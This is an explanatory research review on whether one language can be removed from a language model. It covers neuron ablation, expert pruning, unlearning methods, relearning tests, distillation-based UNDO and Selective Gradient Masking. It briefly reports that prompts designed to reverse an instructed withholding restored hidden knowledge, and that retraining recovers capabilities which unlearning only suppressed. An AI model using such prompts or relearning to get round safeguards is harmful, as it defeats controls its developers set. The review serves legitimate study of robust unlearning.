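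On average, a language other than English had 613 neurons of its own and 2,006 that it shared with between one and eight other languages. So about three-quarters of the neurons that a simpler method might label "Thai" or "Russian" also served another language. English again had far fewer, with 46 of its own and 603 shared.

The researchers picked these neurons using answers to mathematics problems, which may exaggerate how much languages share them. Numerals and equations look much the same in every language, so a neuron that responds to them could appear to be involved in several languages.

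Switching off both a language's own neurons and its shared ones hurt the model's mathematics in that language more than switching off its own neurons alone. Zhang, Lai and colleagues found that the larger cut had no significant effect on other languages. They attribute this to a language's shared neurons being spread fairly evenly over the others. If each of Thai's 2,006 shared neurons were shared with only one of the nine other languages, each of those languages would lose about 220 neurons, while a typical language has about 2,600 in total. The loss would be larger if many neurons were shared with several languages.

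This counts against the strongest version of the view that languages cannot be cut separately. Two languages can share many neurons without depending on each other's neurons, so a cut can be selective even when most of what it removes is shared. The general neurons are the greater obstacle, because they serve all ten languages and dominate the model's middle layers, where language-specific and partly shared neurons were nearly absent.

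Training can also increase sharing. Zhang, Lai and colleagues trained the model to bring its reasoning in Chinese and German closer to its reasoning in English. Average accuracy over the ten languages rose from 57.8 to 63.6 percent. Chinese and German lost an average of 37 neurons of their own and gained 232 shared ones. The languages left out of this training changed almost as much, losing 36 and gaining 205.

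### Whether better models share more

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) compared the neurons that several families of models use for six languages. Later generations in the same family used a larger proportion of shared neurons, and models that were better at multilingual tasks generally did too. Newer models also differ in their training data and in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Anthropic found that shared circuitry increased with scale, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did.

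Tang and colleagues found that language-specific neurons were more specialised in larger models, which seems to be evidence against larger models sharing more between languages. But they examined only the most specialised 1 percent of neurons. A larger model has room for more highly specialised neurons and could still share more of the rest between languages.

If languages share more parts in more capable models, experiments on small models will make removing a language look easier than it is in the most capable ones. The evidence for this is suggestive, but it comes from counting shared parts, not from trying to delete the same language from models of several sizes.

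### Pruning a translation model

To save memory, engineers choose the languages they want a model to keep and delete whatever parts those languages don't seem to need. The parts kept for German and for Japanese should be mostly the same if languages share most of the model, and mostly different if each language occupies its own part.

Some of this work uses mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer has many such networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This makes pruning simple because an engineer can count how often the router picks each expert and delete the rarely used ones whole.

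An early example is Koishekenov, Berard and Nikoulina (2022), in *Memory-efficient NLLB-200*, who pruned Meta's model for translating between 202 languages. It has 1,536 experts, half in an encoder that processes the original text and half in a decoder that writes the translation. They scored each expert $e$ by

$$\text{imp}(e) = \text{top}_1(e) \times \exp(\text{conf}(e))$$

where $\text{top}_1(e)$ is the share of tokens for which the expert is the router's first choice, and $\text{conf}(e)$ is the average weight that the router gives it in those cases. They kept 216 encoder experts chosen for the source language and 72 decoder experts chosen for the target language, and deleted about 80 percent of the total.

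The average translation score over 53 languages fell only slightly, from 36.81 to 36.61 on a scale from 0 to 100. But the choice of experts had to depend on the language, because when Koishekenov and colleagues kept the same 288 experts for every language, the score fell to 35.34, below the 35.81 of a much smaller model without experts.

They also compared the experts kept for different languages, this time keeping a quarter of the total. They measured overlap as the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. In the decoder, the sets for different target languages overlapped by 13 to 39 percent. Two quarters chosen at random would overlap by about 14 percent, so some pairs of languages shared little more than chance would produce. In the encoder, the sets for different source languages overlapped more, by 30 to 50 percent. In this model, at least, the parts used to write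 a language seem more specialised than those used to read it.

### Pruning a general model

Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, found much more overlap in GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight general model. It has 24 layers with 32 experts each, and the router sends each token to four experts in each layer. The researchers had it translate from English into German, Japanese, Bengali or Egyptian Arabic, and ranked the experts by the weight the router gave them.

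With only a quarter of the experts kept, the sets chosen for two different languages overlapped by 74 percent on average, compared with the 16 percent expected from random choices with the same number of experts in each layer. The overlap across all four languages was 58 percent, compared with about 1 percent by chance.

Translation also depended on the shared experts. It failed sooner when the researchers deleted the most heavily used experts first than when they deleted experts at random. They got better results by deleting more experts from the middle layers and keeping more in the layers where routing differed most between the target language and English. Earlier work had found those layers near the beginning and end of the model.

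They then used all four languages to choose one set of experts to keep, and tested it on other languages. With half of the experts removed and no further training, the average translation score for German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Mandarin fell only from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pruned model could still write Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, though none of them had been used to choose the experts, and though Russian and Mandarin use scripts that none of the four chosen languages uses in the same way.

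Part of the overlap probably comes from the setup. Martin and colleagues counted the router's choices over the instruction and the English passage as well as the translation, so all four languages shared the task and a lot of English text. In NLLB-200, the decoder's experts handle only the translation. NLLB-200 also has four times as many experts in each layer, which gives them more room to specialise. The 74 percent figure should therefore not be taken as the proportion of GPT-OSS's German that also serves Japanese. The survival of the three unseen languages is harder to explain away, although the researchers suggest that widely used languages may have spare copies of the parts they depend on.

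Pruning has a similar result in models without experts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, made a German version of Llama 3 8B. They measured how much removing each neuron changed a layer's output on German text, then deleted the 25 percent with the smallest effect. A neuron here is any row or column of a weight matrix, including in the attention heads.

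| Test | Full model | German version |
|---|---|---|
| German reading comprehension | 52.9 | 48.3 |
| German inference | 62.0 | 56.8 |
| General ability, tested in English | 64.1 | 54.7 |

The general English score fell by 15 percent, compared with 8 or 9 percent for the German tests. The model kept most of its English even though the researchers had used only German text to choose what to keep. Most of the neurons that matter for German, or at least enough to keep the model working, must therefore be useful for English too. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they made Chinese and Thai versions.

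### What pruning can show about deletion

Pruning a model for one language can show how much of the model that language doesn't need, and whether different languages need the same parts. It provides little evidence about whether one language could be deleted while keeping the rest, because it removes the parts that matter least to the chosen language. A model pruned for German keeps anything German shares with Thai, and may also keep much of what only Thai uses, since three-quarters of the neurons remain.

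Researchers who prune models also have little reason to check whether the other languages are gone. Zhao and colleagues tested each version in its own language and in English, so their main results don't show whether the German version had lost Thai. Martin and colleagues were pleased that Russian survived because it made the smaller model more useful, but the same result would be a failure for someone trying to remove Russian.

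A proper test of deletion would remove one language and keep everything else, check that language as well as the others, and then run a relearning test. Martin and colleagues ran something close to a relearning test for a different purpose. After they deleted 87.5 percent of GPT-OSS's experts, the model produced invalid output for every input, so by any ordinary test it had lost all its languages. They then trained it on a total of 10,000 translations from English into five languages. Its average score returned to 0.871, compared with 0.942 for the original model. Translation into English recovered almost completely, to 0.930 compared with 0.958 originally, although the training had included only translation out of English.

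Ten thousand examples are far too few to teach a model five languages from scratch, so most of what it needed must already have been in the remaining eighth of the experts and the parts of the model that the researchers had left alone.

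## The case that unlearning after training hides a language without removing it

Lee and colleagues think that after an attempt to make a trained model forget a language, retraining can usually recover most of the ability easily, as it could after the pruning of GPT-OSS.

### Forgetting a language without changing the weights

Some methods hide a language without changing the weights. Li and colleagues made Meta's Llama 3 8B forget English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic, one at a time. They measured the effect with MLQA, a reading test in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a short passage. Their two methods involve no training. Both record how the model's neurons behave on passages in the target language, then intervene while the model is running. Setting them up took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

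One of the methods, Neuron Adjust, changes the number that enters a neuron's activation function. Li and colleagues collect these numbers for the target language and for the languages they want to keep, and fit a bell curve to each collection. For a given neuron, let $\mu_f$ and $\sigma_f$ be the average and standard deviation on the target language, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ the same figures for the rest. When the running model produces a new value $v$, the method works out how well that value fits each curve. If it fits the languages to keep at least as well, nothing happens. If it fits the target language better, then more often than not the method replaces it with

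$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\,\frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose a neuron averages 2 on Spanish, with a standard deviation of 1, and 0 on the other languages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 3 is one standard deviation above the Spanish average, so the method changes it to −0.5, one standard deviation below the average for the other languages. The new value is typical of those languages, and the method deliberately reverses the direction of the deviation as a penalty that scrambles the neuron's signal.

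Li and colleagues applied this to the 5 percent of neurons with the largest difference between the two averages. It worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi. When they targeted German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, at least one of the other languages also got much worse. They suggest that the model uses a common set of neuron values for these languages. The four have no obvious common feature, since they come from different families and use three scripts.

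The other method, Key Space Detection, stops the model and prints "Your query is not valid." For each neuron in a layer, it sets a range equal to the target language's average value plus or minus $\alpha$ standard deviations, and it blocks a query only if every neuron is inside its range. A larger $\alpha$ blocks more of the target language but eventually blocks other text too. This method did less damage to other languages than Neuron Adjust because few unrelated queries match on every neuron at once. Neuron Adjust checks each neuron separately, so it changes some values on unrelated text. Li and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so their figures probably make the methods look slightly better than they are.

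Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam in English, fell by less than 5 percent under both methods, whichever language the model was supposed to have forgotten. This was true even when that language was English, although a model that had lost English would have failed the exam. The methods must have blocked something narrower, probably English passages like those in the reading test, the source of Li and colleagues' examples of each language.

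Both methods are add-ons that anyone with the weights can delete, so they only suppress a language. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the check in place, and suppression may be enough if the company only needs to stop ordinary users from using a language.

An add-on can also fail without anyone deleting it. *DUET* (2026) describes a model instructed to withhold what it knew about Harry Potter. The instruction cut its score for recalling the material from 40.0 to 4.5, but prompts designed to reverse the instruction raised it back to 37.6. When the researchers instead trained the withholding behaviour into a model's weights, its score stayed low under the same prompts. The training made the knowledge harder to reach through prompts, but this result doesn't show whether retraining would bring it back.

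Fabien Roger describes current unlearning techniques as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal" in his essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024). Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests it could still answer. Roger and Aghyad Deeb tested for this in the paper the essay discusses. They retrained models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on the others. The facts were independent, so learning the date of one event would not help a model guess the date of another. If unlearning had removed the information, accuracy on the other facts should have stayed low. Instead it rose, and no technique came close to halving it.

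This test doesn't work for languages, because Korean sentences are not independent. A model learns something about the rest of Korean from every page of Korean it trains on, so checking whether a language has been removed requires the relearning test and its comparison with a filtered model.

### Training Korean out of a small model

Lee and colleagues could make that comparison because they trained all their models from scratch. Their reference model had 100 million parameters and learned from a billion tokens of English web pages and a billion tokens of Korean ones. The filtered model had the same design and learned from only the English pages.

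They then tried to make the reference model forget Korean with three standard methods. Each one trains the model further to reduce a quantity with two parts, one that discourages Korean and one that protects English. The simplest is gradient difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{difference}} = -L_{\text{Korean}} + L_{\text{English}}$$

Here $L_{\text{Korean}}$ and $L_{\text{English}}$ are the model's ordinary losses on text in each language. Because of the minus sign, the quantity falls as the model gets worse at Korean.

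Entropy maximisation has a more definite aim. It trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability whenever it reads Korean:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{entropy}} = L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{English}}$$

$L_{\text{uniform}}$ measures how far the model's predictions on Korean text are from equal probabilities. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$:

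$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For two tokens, it is 0.51 between equal probabilities and a 90–10 split.

The third method, representation misdirection, works on the activity inside the model rather than on its predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{misdirection}} = L_{\text{misdirect}} + L_{\text{preserve}}$$

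$L_{\text{misdirect}}$ is the squared distance between the model's activations on Korean text, in certain layers, and a randomly chosen direction. $L_{\text{preserve}}$ is the squared distance between its current activations on English text and its original ones. Training therefore pushes the model's internal representation of Korean towards something meaningless while keeping its representation of English close to the original.

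Lee and colleagues ran each method at eight strengths. The table gives the losses for every method at its strongest setting, and for misdirection at its weakest setting as well.

| Method | English loss | Korean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.94 | 3.47 |
| Gradient difference | 5.08 | 35.13 |
| Entropy maximisation | 4.99 | 12.38 |
| Misdirection, gentlest | 5.46 | 7.27 |
| Misdirection, strongest | 9.85 | 11.28 |

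Entropy maximisation stopped almost exactly at the Korean loss that blind guessing would give, about 12.45, while gradient difference went far past it. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (Luong and Chen, 2026) explains why methods that simply reward worse performance on the forget set tend to go too far. Such a method can always score better by making the model worse, so how much the model forgets depends on the length and strength of training. In the paper's experiments with facts about fictional authors, several of these methods went from forgetting too little to too much as training strength increased.

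Misdirection barely separated the two languages. Even at its gentlest, it raised English perplexity from 139 to 235, while the model's Korean predictions were still far from blind guessing. At its strongest, it raised English perplexity to about 19,000.

Entropy maximisation did very well on these losses, and by Lee and colleagues' count it needed labels for less than 0.01 percent of the training text. But in the relearning test, the model regained Korean quickly, as it did after the other two methods, and much faster than the filtered model could learn it.

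### Matching a model that never learned Korean

Perhaps those methods had the wrong target. A model that assigns equal probabilities to all tokens, or is confidently wrong, doesn't behave like a model that has never seen Korean. A better method might make the unlearned model behave identically to one that has never seen Korean.

Lee and colleagues therefore tested the ideal case. They trained the reference model, which knew Korean, to copy the filtered model's predictions on English and Korean text until the divergence between the two models' predictions was close to zero. No developer would do this in practice, because anyone who had the filtered model would just use it. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized network to copy the same predictions.

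All three models now behaved almost identically, but in the relearning test, the model that had once known Korean learned it much faster than the filtered model at every learning rate Lee and colleagues tried. The model that had started from random weights was about as slow as the filtered model.

This happens because the training constrained only the model's outputs, and very different weights can give the same outputs. For example, a toy network might output $a \times b \times x$, where $x$ is the input, $a$ holds something the network has learned about Korean, and $b$ controls how much of it reaches the output. A network with $a = 5$ and $b = 0$ and one with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0$ both always output zero, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

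If both networks are then trained to produce Korean again, the first step changes $b$ by an amount proportional to $a$, and the output changes by $a$ times that amount. The change in output is thus proportional to $a^2$, which is 25 in one network and 0.01 in the other, so the network that kept its Korean initially recovers 2,500 times as fast. Training it for longer to output zero would not have prevented this, because once $b$ is zero, that training no longer changes $a$.

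Something similar seems to happen when real models unlearn facts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* found that unlearning mostly changed a model's later layers and left the early representations shared between languages largely intact. Adding a single direction to a model's activity recovered about half of the lost knowledge in one model and 90 percent in another.

Still, fast relearning might not prove that the knowledge survived. One reader of Roger's essay imagined cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model with a magical scalpel. The cut might leave a hole of exactly the right shape for a little retraining to fill. Similarly, a model that had lost all its Korean could relearn it quickly if its other parts were still arranged to work with Korean. Roger replied that a hole so easy to fill would be little comfort, since someone trying to misuse the model could fill it too.

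Lee and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish a model that retains some Korean from one that has lost it but kept a structure that makes Korean easy to relearn. The difference probably doesn't matter to a developer worried about misuse. It matters more for understanding how models store languages, because this ambiguity makes fast relearning weaker evidence about what exactly is still in the weights.

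Matching outputs is also harder to verify outside an experiment like this one. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small models and then tried to make the models forget them. They compared the results with models trained the same way without those facts. Some of the unlearned models matched well on the wordings used in training. On new wordings of the same facts, however, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than if they had never learned the facts, which makes the correct tokens about 17 times as probable. These models passed the usual comparison even though they had not properly hidden the facts. Lee and colleagues' result is more worrying in one respect, because their model closely matched the filtered one across ordinary Korean text and still relearned the language fast.

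### Distilling into a fresh network

The control in that experiment suggested a remedy. If the problem is what remains in the old weights, a developer could copy the model's behaviour into new ones through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

Lee and colleagues first suppressed Korean in the reference model with one of the three standard methods. They then used that model as the teacher for a student model of the same size, which started from random weights. They trained the student to copy the teacher's predictions on all of the original mixture of English and Korean text, without labels.

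The teacher's predictions on English text contain a lot of information about English. After entropy maximisation, though, the teacher gives nearly every token the same probability on Korean text, so a student that copies its predictions learns almost nothing about Korean. The teacher's weights may still hold plenty of Korean, but the student doesn't receive those weights.

The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as the filtered model. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee connects this to research on how hidden traits pass between models. A teacher can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, but only if the student started from the same initial weights, so starting the student from new random weights prevents this transfer.

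The remedy depends on how well unlearning suppressed the language in the teacher. A student can learn from any trace of the language left in the teacher's outputs. In a parallel experiment on arithmetic, a student whose teacher had been poorly suppressed relearned faster than the others.

In the discussion of the LessWrong post by Lee and colleagues, Roger questioned whether distilling an unlearned teacher into a student was much different from filtering. He argued that a method like misdirection roughly teaches a model to produce noise when text looks harmful and to behave normally otherwise, so the unlearned teacher only sorts the training text. A developer could instead label a small sample, train a classifier on it, and use the classifier to decide which text the student should skip.

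Addie Foote, one of the paper's authors, replied that a teacher can also reveal hidden information on harmless text. Suppose a company has data centres in two cities and the developer wants to hide one of them. A sentence about the other data centre will still lead the teacher to give both cities a high probability. A student that copies those probabilities learns about both, even though its training text contained no forbidden sentences. In an early experiment on children's stories, Foote and her colleagues found that removing the forget-set text before distillation did not stop the student from learning what they wanted to hide.

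In the same discussion, though, Foote reports that filtering before distillation did work for Korean, because English and Korean text are so different. A teacher model given an English page is unlikely to predict Korean words. Roger's criticism is therefore strongest in the case that Lee and colleagues tested. Korean is easy to detect, so a developer who is going to distil a model anyway could leave the Korean pages out. Unlearning the teacher first would have an advantage only for a capability that is harder to distinguish from the rest, and neither side had run the experiment that would measure that advantage.

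### Trading computation for robustness

Training a student from nothing is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the teacher. They call the method UNDO, short for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It suppresses the language, damages all the weights, and then repairs the model by distillation from the undamaged teacher. The damage follows the formula

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

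where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the teacher's weights, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network, $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.50 that receives noise of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. If $\alpha$ is zero, nothing changes. If both are 1, the student is an entirely new network.

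The amount of damage, $\alpha$, mattered much more than the size of the noise, $\beta$. For most values of $\alpha$, Lee and colleagues could vary $\beta$ widely with little effect, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. The important step seems to be weakening the old structure everywhere.

They scored robustness on a scale from the suppressed model to the filtered one:

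$$\text{robustness}=\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{filtered}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

$P$ is how well each model does in Korean after the relearning test. If the Korean loss fell back to 4 in the suppressed model, 6 in the filtered model and 5 in the UNDO model, the robustness would be 0.5. For Korean, robustness rose roughly linearly with compute, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. The strongest setting matched the filtered model with 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed to train that model from scratch.

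That saving is smaller than it sounds, because the developer has already paid for the original model and the 60 to 80 percent is an additional cost. Comparing that cost with retraining makes sense if someone discovers the problem after training, but a developer who knew from the start that Korean had to be removed could have filtered it out of the training text and paid only once.

Lee and colleagues also measured computation in training steps. Each distillation step requires a prediction from the teacher as well as an update to the student. By a common rule of thumb, a prediction takes about a third as much computation as a full training step. By that estimate, 60 to 80 percent of the steps would take about 80 to 107 percent as much computation as training the filtered model, eliminating most of the saving in computation.

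Roger found the results disappointing for a similar reason. He had hoped such a method could achieve near-perfect robustness with 1 percent of the original computation, but reaching even 50 percent robustness took about 30 percent, which he called "brutally expensive". Foote answered that these percentages could change, since AI companies probably have better ways to distil models and often distil them anyway. Both were surprised that full distillation took about as much computation as training the filtered model. Roger would have expected about a tenth. Foote guessed that the distillation settings were poor, or that the original models had received too little training, which would make retraining seem to need unusually little computation. If either guess is right, UNDO could require a smaller share of the original computation in a large model than it did here.

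Bruce Lee suspects that no method will remove a capability from a finished model both robustly and with little compute, because training builds weights that support many abilities at once. In his view, a developer has to damage the model enough to break up the structure behind the capability, and even then can't be sure it is gone until the model passes a relearning test. The Korean results fit this view, but they come from three suppression methods and a very small model, so they can't rule out better methods.

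### The damage to English and what remains untested

The Korean experiments measure collateral damage only by the loss on English web pages. Entropy maximisation raised that loss by only about 0.05. UNDO can raise it further, because the repair stops once the student reaches 95 percent of the teacher's performance in English. If a student's English loss is 5 percent higher than the teacher's, its perplexity is almost 30 percent higher, which is no longer a trivial increase.

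The models handled only English and Korean, so there was no third language to damage. The two languages are also unrelated and use different scripts, whereas the damage from disabling neurons or weights often spread to languages that shared an ancestor or script with the targeted one. This makes removing Korean an easy version of the problem, and removing Spanish while sparing Portuguese would be a much better test of whether unlearning and distillation can separate languages cleanly.

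Lee and colleagues also didn't ask the model questions in Korean or test whether it retained anything it had learned from Korean pages. The model probably couldn't have answered questions well in either language, since its English perplexity was 139 before any unlearning.

It is unclear how well the method would work on a larger model. When Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to remove hazardous knowledge, light damage lowered its MMLU score from 55 to 49 percent. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that had worked for Korean, the score fell to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. They attribute this to the repair rather than the method, because their resources limited them to 0.015 percent as much text as Google had used to train the model. Repairing the model in the Korean experiment at that setting took about 35 percent of its original training text.

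### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 aim to make unlearning more robust without building a new network, though they were tested on facts rather than languages. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds a step that targets minor components of a model's internal representations. Adding this step to unlearning methods reduced how much retraining recovered on questions about biology, cybersecurity and the dates of events. The paper also tested sharpness-aware training, which is meant to make a model's behaviour insensitive to small changes in its weights, and found that it helped inconsistently. In Lee and colleagues' Korean and arithmetic experiments, the protection from that approach had also failed under longer retraining.

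Luong and Chen come closer to the idea behind UNDO. They start with a model that has learned some facts through extra training, and a copy saved before that training. They move the model's weights part of the way back towards the old copy, briefly retrain on the text they want to keep, and see how the predictions have changed. Whatever this retraining does not restore probably came from the forget set. They use those changes to estimate what a filtered model would predict, train the model they started with towards that estimate, and repeat.

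If a model's outputs changed in exact proportion to changes in its weights, each such move back would provably cover a fixed fraction of the distance to the filtered model. Real models don't meet this condition exactly, but in one test the estimate captured about 80 percent of the true difference. On facts about fictional authors, the finished models were on average 3.7 times closer to the filtered model than the next-best method's models were, and they stayed close to it in relearning tests.

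This is the best evidence so far that unlearning with little compute might survive retraining, but the method would be hard to apply to Korean. It needs a copy of the model from before it learned the forget set, and a model usually learns its languages from the beginning of training. The only earlier copy without any Korean might be the random weights it started from. Moving the model part of the way back to random weights is the same operation UNDO uses to damage a model when $\beta = 1$, and UNDO took a lot of compute because it had to repair the model after that much damage.

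Damaging only the weights that matter most for the target might take less compute. Several people proposed this in the discussion of Lee and colleagues' post, and Roger guessed that it could reduce the compute needed to 1 percent of that used in the original training. For a language, the maps of language-specific neurons and regions would be an obvious place to start. Another participant expected the approach to work best on narrow capabilities that occupy a small part of the model, such as a single fact, and to become impossible beyond some level of breadth and entanglement. Korean is among the broadest capabilities a model can have. Damaging only its own neurons would also leave intact the many parts it shares with other languages, which might let the model relearn it quickly.

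## The case for isolating a language during training

Unlearning, pruning and ablation all start with a model that has already learned the language, which makes it hard to tell which weights matter for it. A developer who knows in advance that they may need to remove Spanish could instead set some parameters aside before training and make the model learn Spanish there. They could then remove Spanish by just deleting those parameters.

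This plan can work even if Spanish and English overlap, because the parameters the developer means to keep can learn what the two languages share by training on English text alone. The Spanish parameters only need to add the rest.

### Controlling which weights learn from which text

During training, the model predicts each token of a passage in the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training program works back from the errors to find each weight's gradient (the rate at which the loss changes with that weight) and uses it to adjust the weight. Normally, training on any passage can change any weight.

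Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed altering the backward pass so that each passage changes only chosen parts of the network. If $v$ is a unit in the network and $u$ stands for each unit that receives its output, the altered gradient is

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

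Here $L$ is the loss, the tilde marks an altered gradient, and $\alpha_{vu}$ is a number the developer chooses for each kind of text. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, no gradient passes back through that connection. The forward pass stays the same, so the model uses all its parts to make a prediction, but training updates only some of them.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. Their forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added extra neurons to some layers. They then slowed or even reversed learning in the original parts of those layers on chosen tokens in the forget set, so that most of the learning would happen in the extra neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories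 to repair the damage.

When every tree story was labelled, a filtered model was still the hardest to retrain on tree stories. Gradient routing beat filtering when some labels were missing, both before and after the models were retrained on 64 tree stories. But it also made the model worse at other stories, and this damage grew with the amount of text routed.

### Selective Gradient Masking, step by step

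Shilov and colleagues adapted the idea to Spanish with a method called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. Their main model has 12 layers, each with 32 attention heads and a feed-forward network of 2,048 neurons. In every layer they set aside one head and 64 neurons for Spanish. These contain about 1.2 million of the model's 64 million parameters, or less than 2 percent.

They then sort the training text into three groups: text that a classifier confidently identifies as Spanish, text it confidently identifies as English, and everything else. In the simplest version of the experiment, all the Spanish text is labelled, but only a random quarter of the English text is.

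| Training text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Spanish | Whole model | Spanish parameters only |
| Labelled English | Spanish parameters set to zero | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Whole model | All |

On text labelled as Spanish, the training program calculates every gradient as usual, then sets the gradients of the kept parameters to zero before updating the model. The Spanish parameters therefore learn to correct whatever the rest of the model gets wrong about Spanish.

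When the model trains on text labelled as English, the Spanish parameters do not contribute to the prediction and are not updated. The rest of the model therefore learns to predict English without them. Otherwise, it might come to rely on the Spanish parameters for some of its English, and deleting them would then damage the model's English as well as its Spanish.

Unlabelled text gets ordinary training. When training ends, the developer sets the Spanish parameters to zero permanently.

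The earlier method blocks the learning signal at a neuron, which causes two problems. It changes the signal that reaches the parts of the network before that neuron, which disrupts their training. It also fails to protect the weights that carry the neuron's output forward, because the backward pass reaches them before the block, so Spanish text can still change them. SGTM avoids both problems by leaving the signal alone and zeroing the gradients of the weights themselves. It also covers every layer, whereas Cloud and colleagues covered only some.

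In the Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues made an exception for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. They let both languages update them because Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't. With 50,257 tokens and 512 numbers for each, the embeddings make up about 40 percent of the model, and all of them remained after the deletion.

### Removing Spanish from a model of children's stories

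The training text was TinyStories, a collection of very simple children's stories with 466 million English tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku translated all of it into Spanish, producing 718 million tokens. The Spanish version has more tokens because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and breaks Spanish words into more pieces. Training made one pass through the whole bilingual collection.

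Shilov and colleagues removed the labels from a random share of the Spanish stories to imitate an imperfect classifier. A filter using the same classifier would let those stories through, so the researchers compared SGTM with models trained on the text left after such filtering.

When filtering missed just 1 percent of the Spanish, about 7 million tokens, the resulting model predicted Spanish much better than one trained with perfect filtering. With the same 1 percent unlabelled, SGTM produced a Spanish loss almost as high as perfect filtering did. SGTM also outperformed the earlier form of gradient routing at every error rate tested, with a higher Spanish loss and a lower English loss.

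However, SGTM was worse at English than the filtered models. Its final English loss roughly matched what the 99 percent filter had reached 80 percent of the way through training. SGTM might therefore have been bad at Spanish only because it was a worse model in general. To check, Shilov and colleagues compared the models throughout training and found that SGTM had the higher Spanish loss at any given English loss.

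The 80 percent figure understates the extra computation SGTM needs. Every story appears once in each language, so SGTM trained on nearly twice as many stories as the model with the 99 percent filter. A developer who wanted only an English model could have reached the same English loss by filtering, with about 40 percent as much training. The extra training makes more sense if the developer also wants to use the model before deleting its Spanish parameters. Even then, the default settings might not be suitable, since in the paper's biology experiment they left the model poor at biology even before the deletion.

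Shilov and colleagues also varied how often the classifier made the opposite mistake, labelling English stories as Spanish. A filter discards these stories. SGTM uses them to train only the Spanish parameters, so removing those parameters also removes most of what the model learned from the stories. Across most combinations of the two error rates, SGTM left the model worse at English than filtering did. But SGTM removed more Spanish, as measured by loss, whenever the classifier missed any Spanish, and this advantage was particularly large when the classifier caught between 40 and 80 percent of the Spanish.

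A classifier can find nearly all the text in a real language, so the loss in English performance from SGTM would be justified mainly for removing capabilities whose text is harder to label.

### Correcting the losses after deletion

A high loss after a deletion can overstate how much capability the model has lost. Suppose the model now gives the word "que" a probability of one in a million everywhere. Each "que" in a Spanish text then adds a loss of 13.8. If the word makes up 3 percent of Spanish tokens, a model that always gave it a probability of 3 percent would have a loss of 3.5 on it. A single adjustment to the damaged model's output would remove most of the difference.

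The correction that Shilov and colleagues fitted to each model makes such adjustments by adding one fixed number to the score for each token in the vocabulary. The correction can make "que" more likely overall, but it can't teach the model where "que" belongs in a sentence. They fitted it by minimising

$$L_{\text{Spanish}} + 100\,L_{\text{English}}$$

The same correction applies to English text, and the heavy weight on English keeps the correction from lowering the Spanish loss at English's expense. The filtered models got the same correction, with access to Spanish text they had never trained on, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

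A high loss after this correction is better evidence of removal than a high loss before it. But the correction undoes only the simplest kind of suppression, since changing 50,257 fixed numbers would not restore the model's access to any detailed knowledge of Spanish still in its weights.

### Measuring leakage

The parameters that remain after the deletion learned from any unlabeled Spanish stories. Shilov and colleagues use the term "leakage" for how much Spanish these parameters learned. They measure it as the amount of Spanish text an ordinary model would need to be trained on to become equally good at the language.

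They first trained several ordinary models on all the English plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded the Spanish loss of each. Then they took the Spanish loss of an SGTM model after deletion and found the amount of Spanish that gives the same loss in ordinary training, estimating between the two nearest models where necessary. Leakage is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give the same loss in ordinary training}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in SGTM training}}$$

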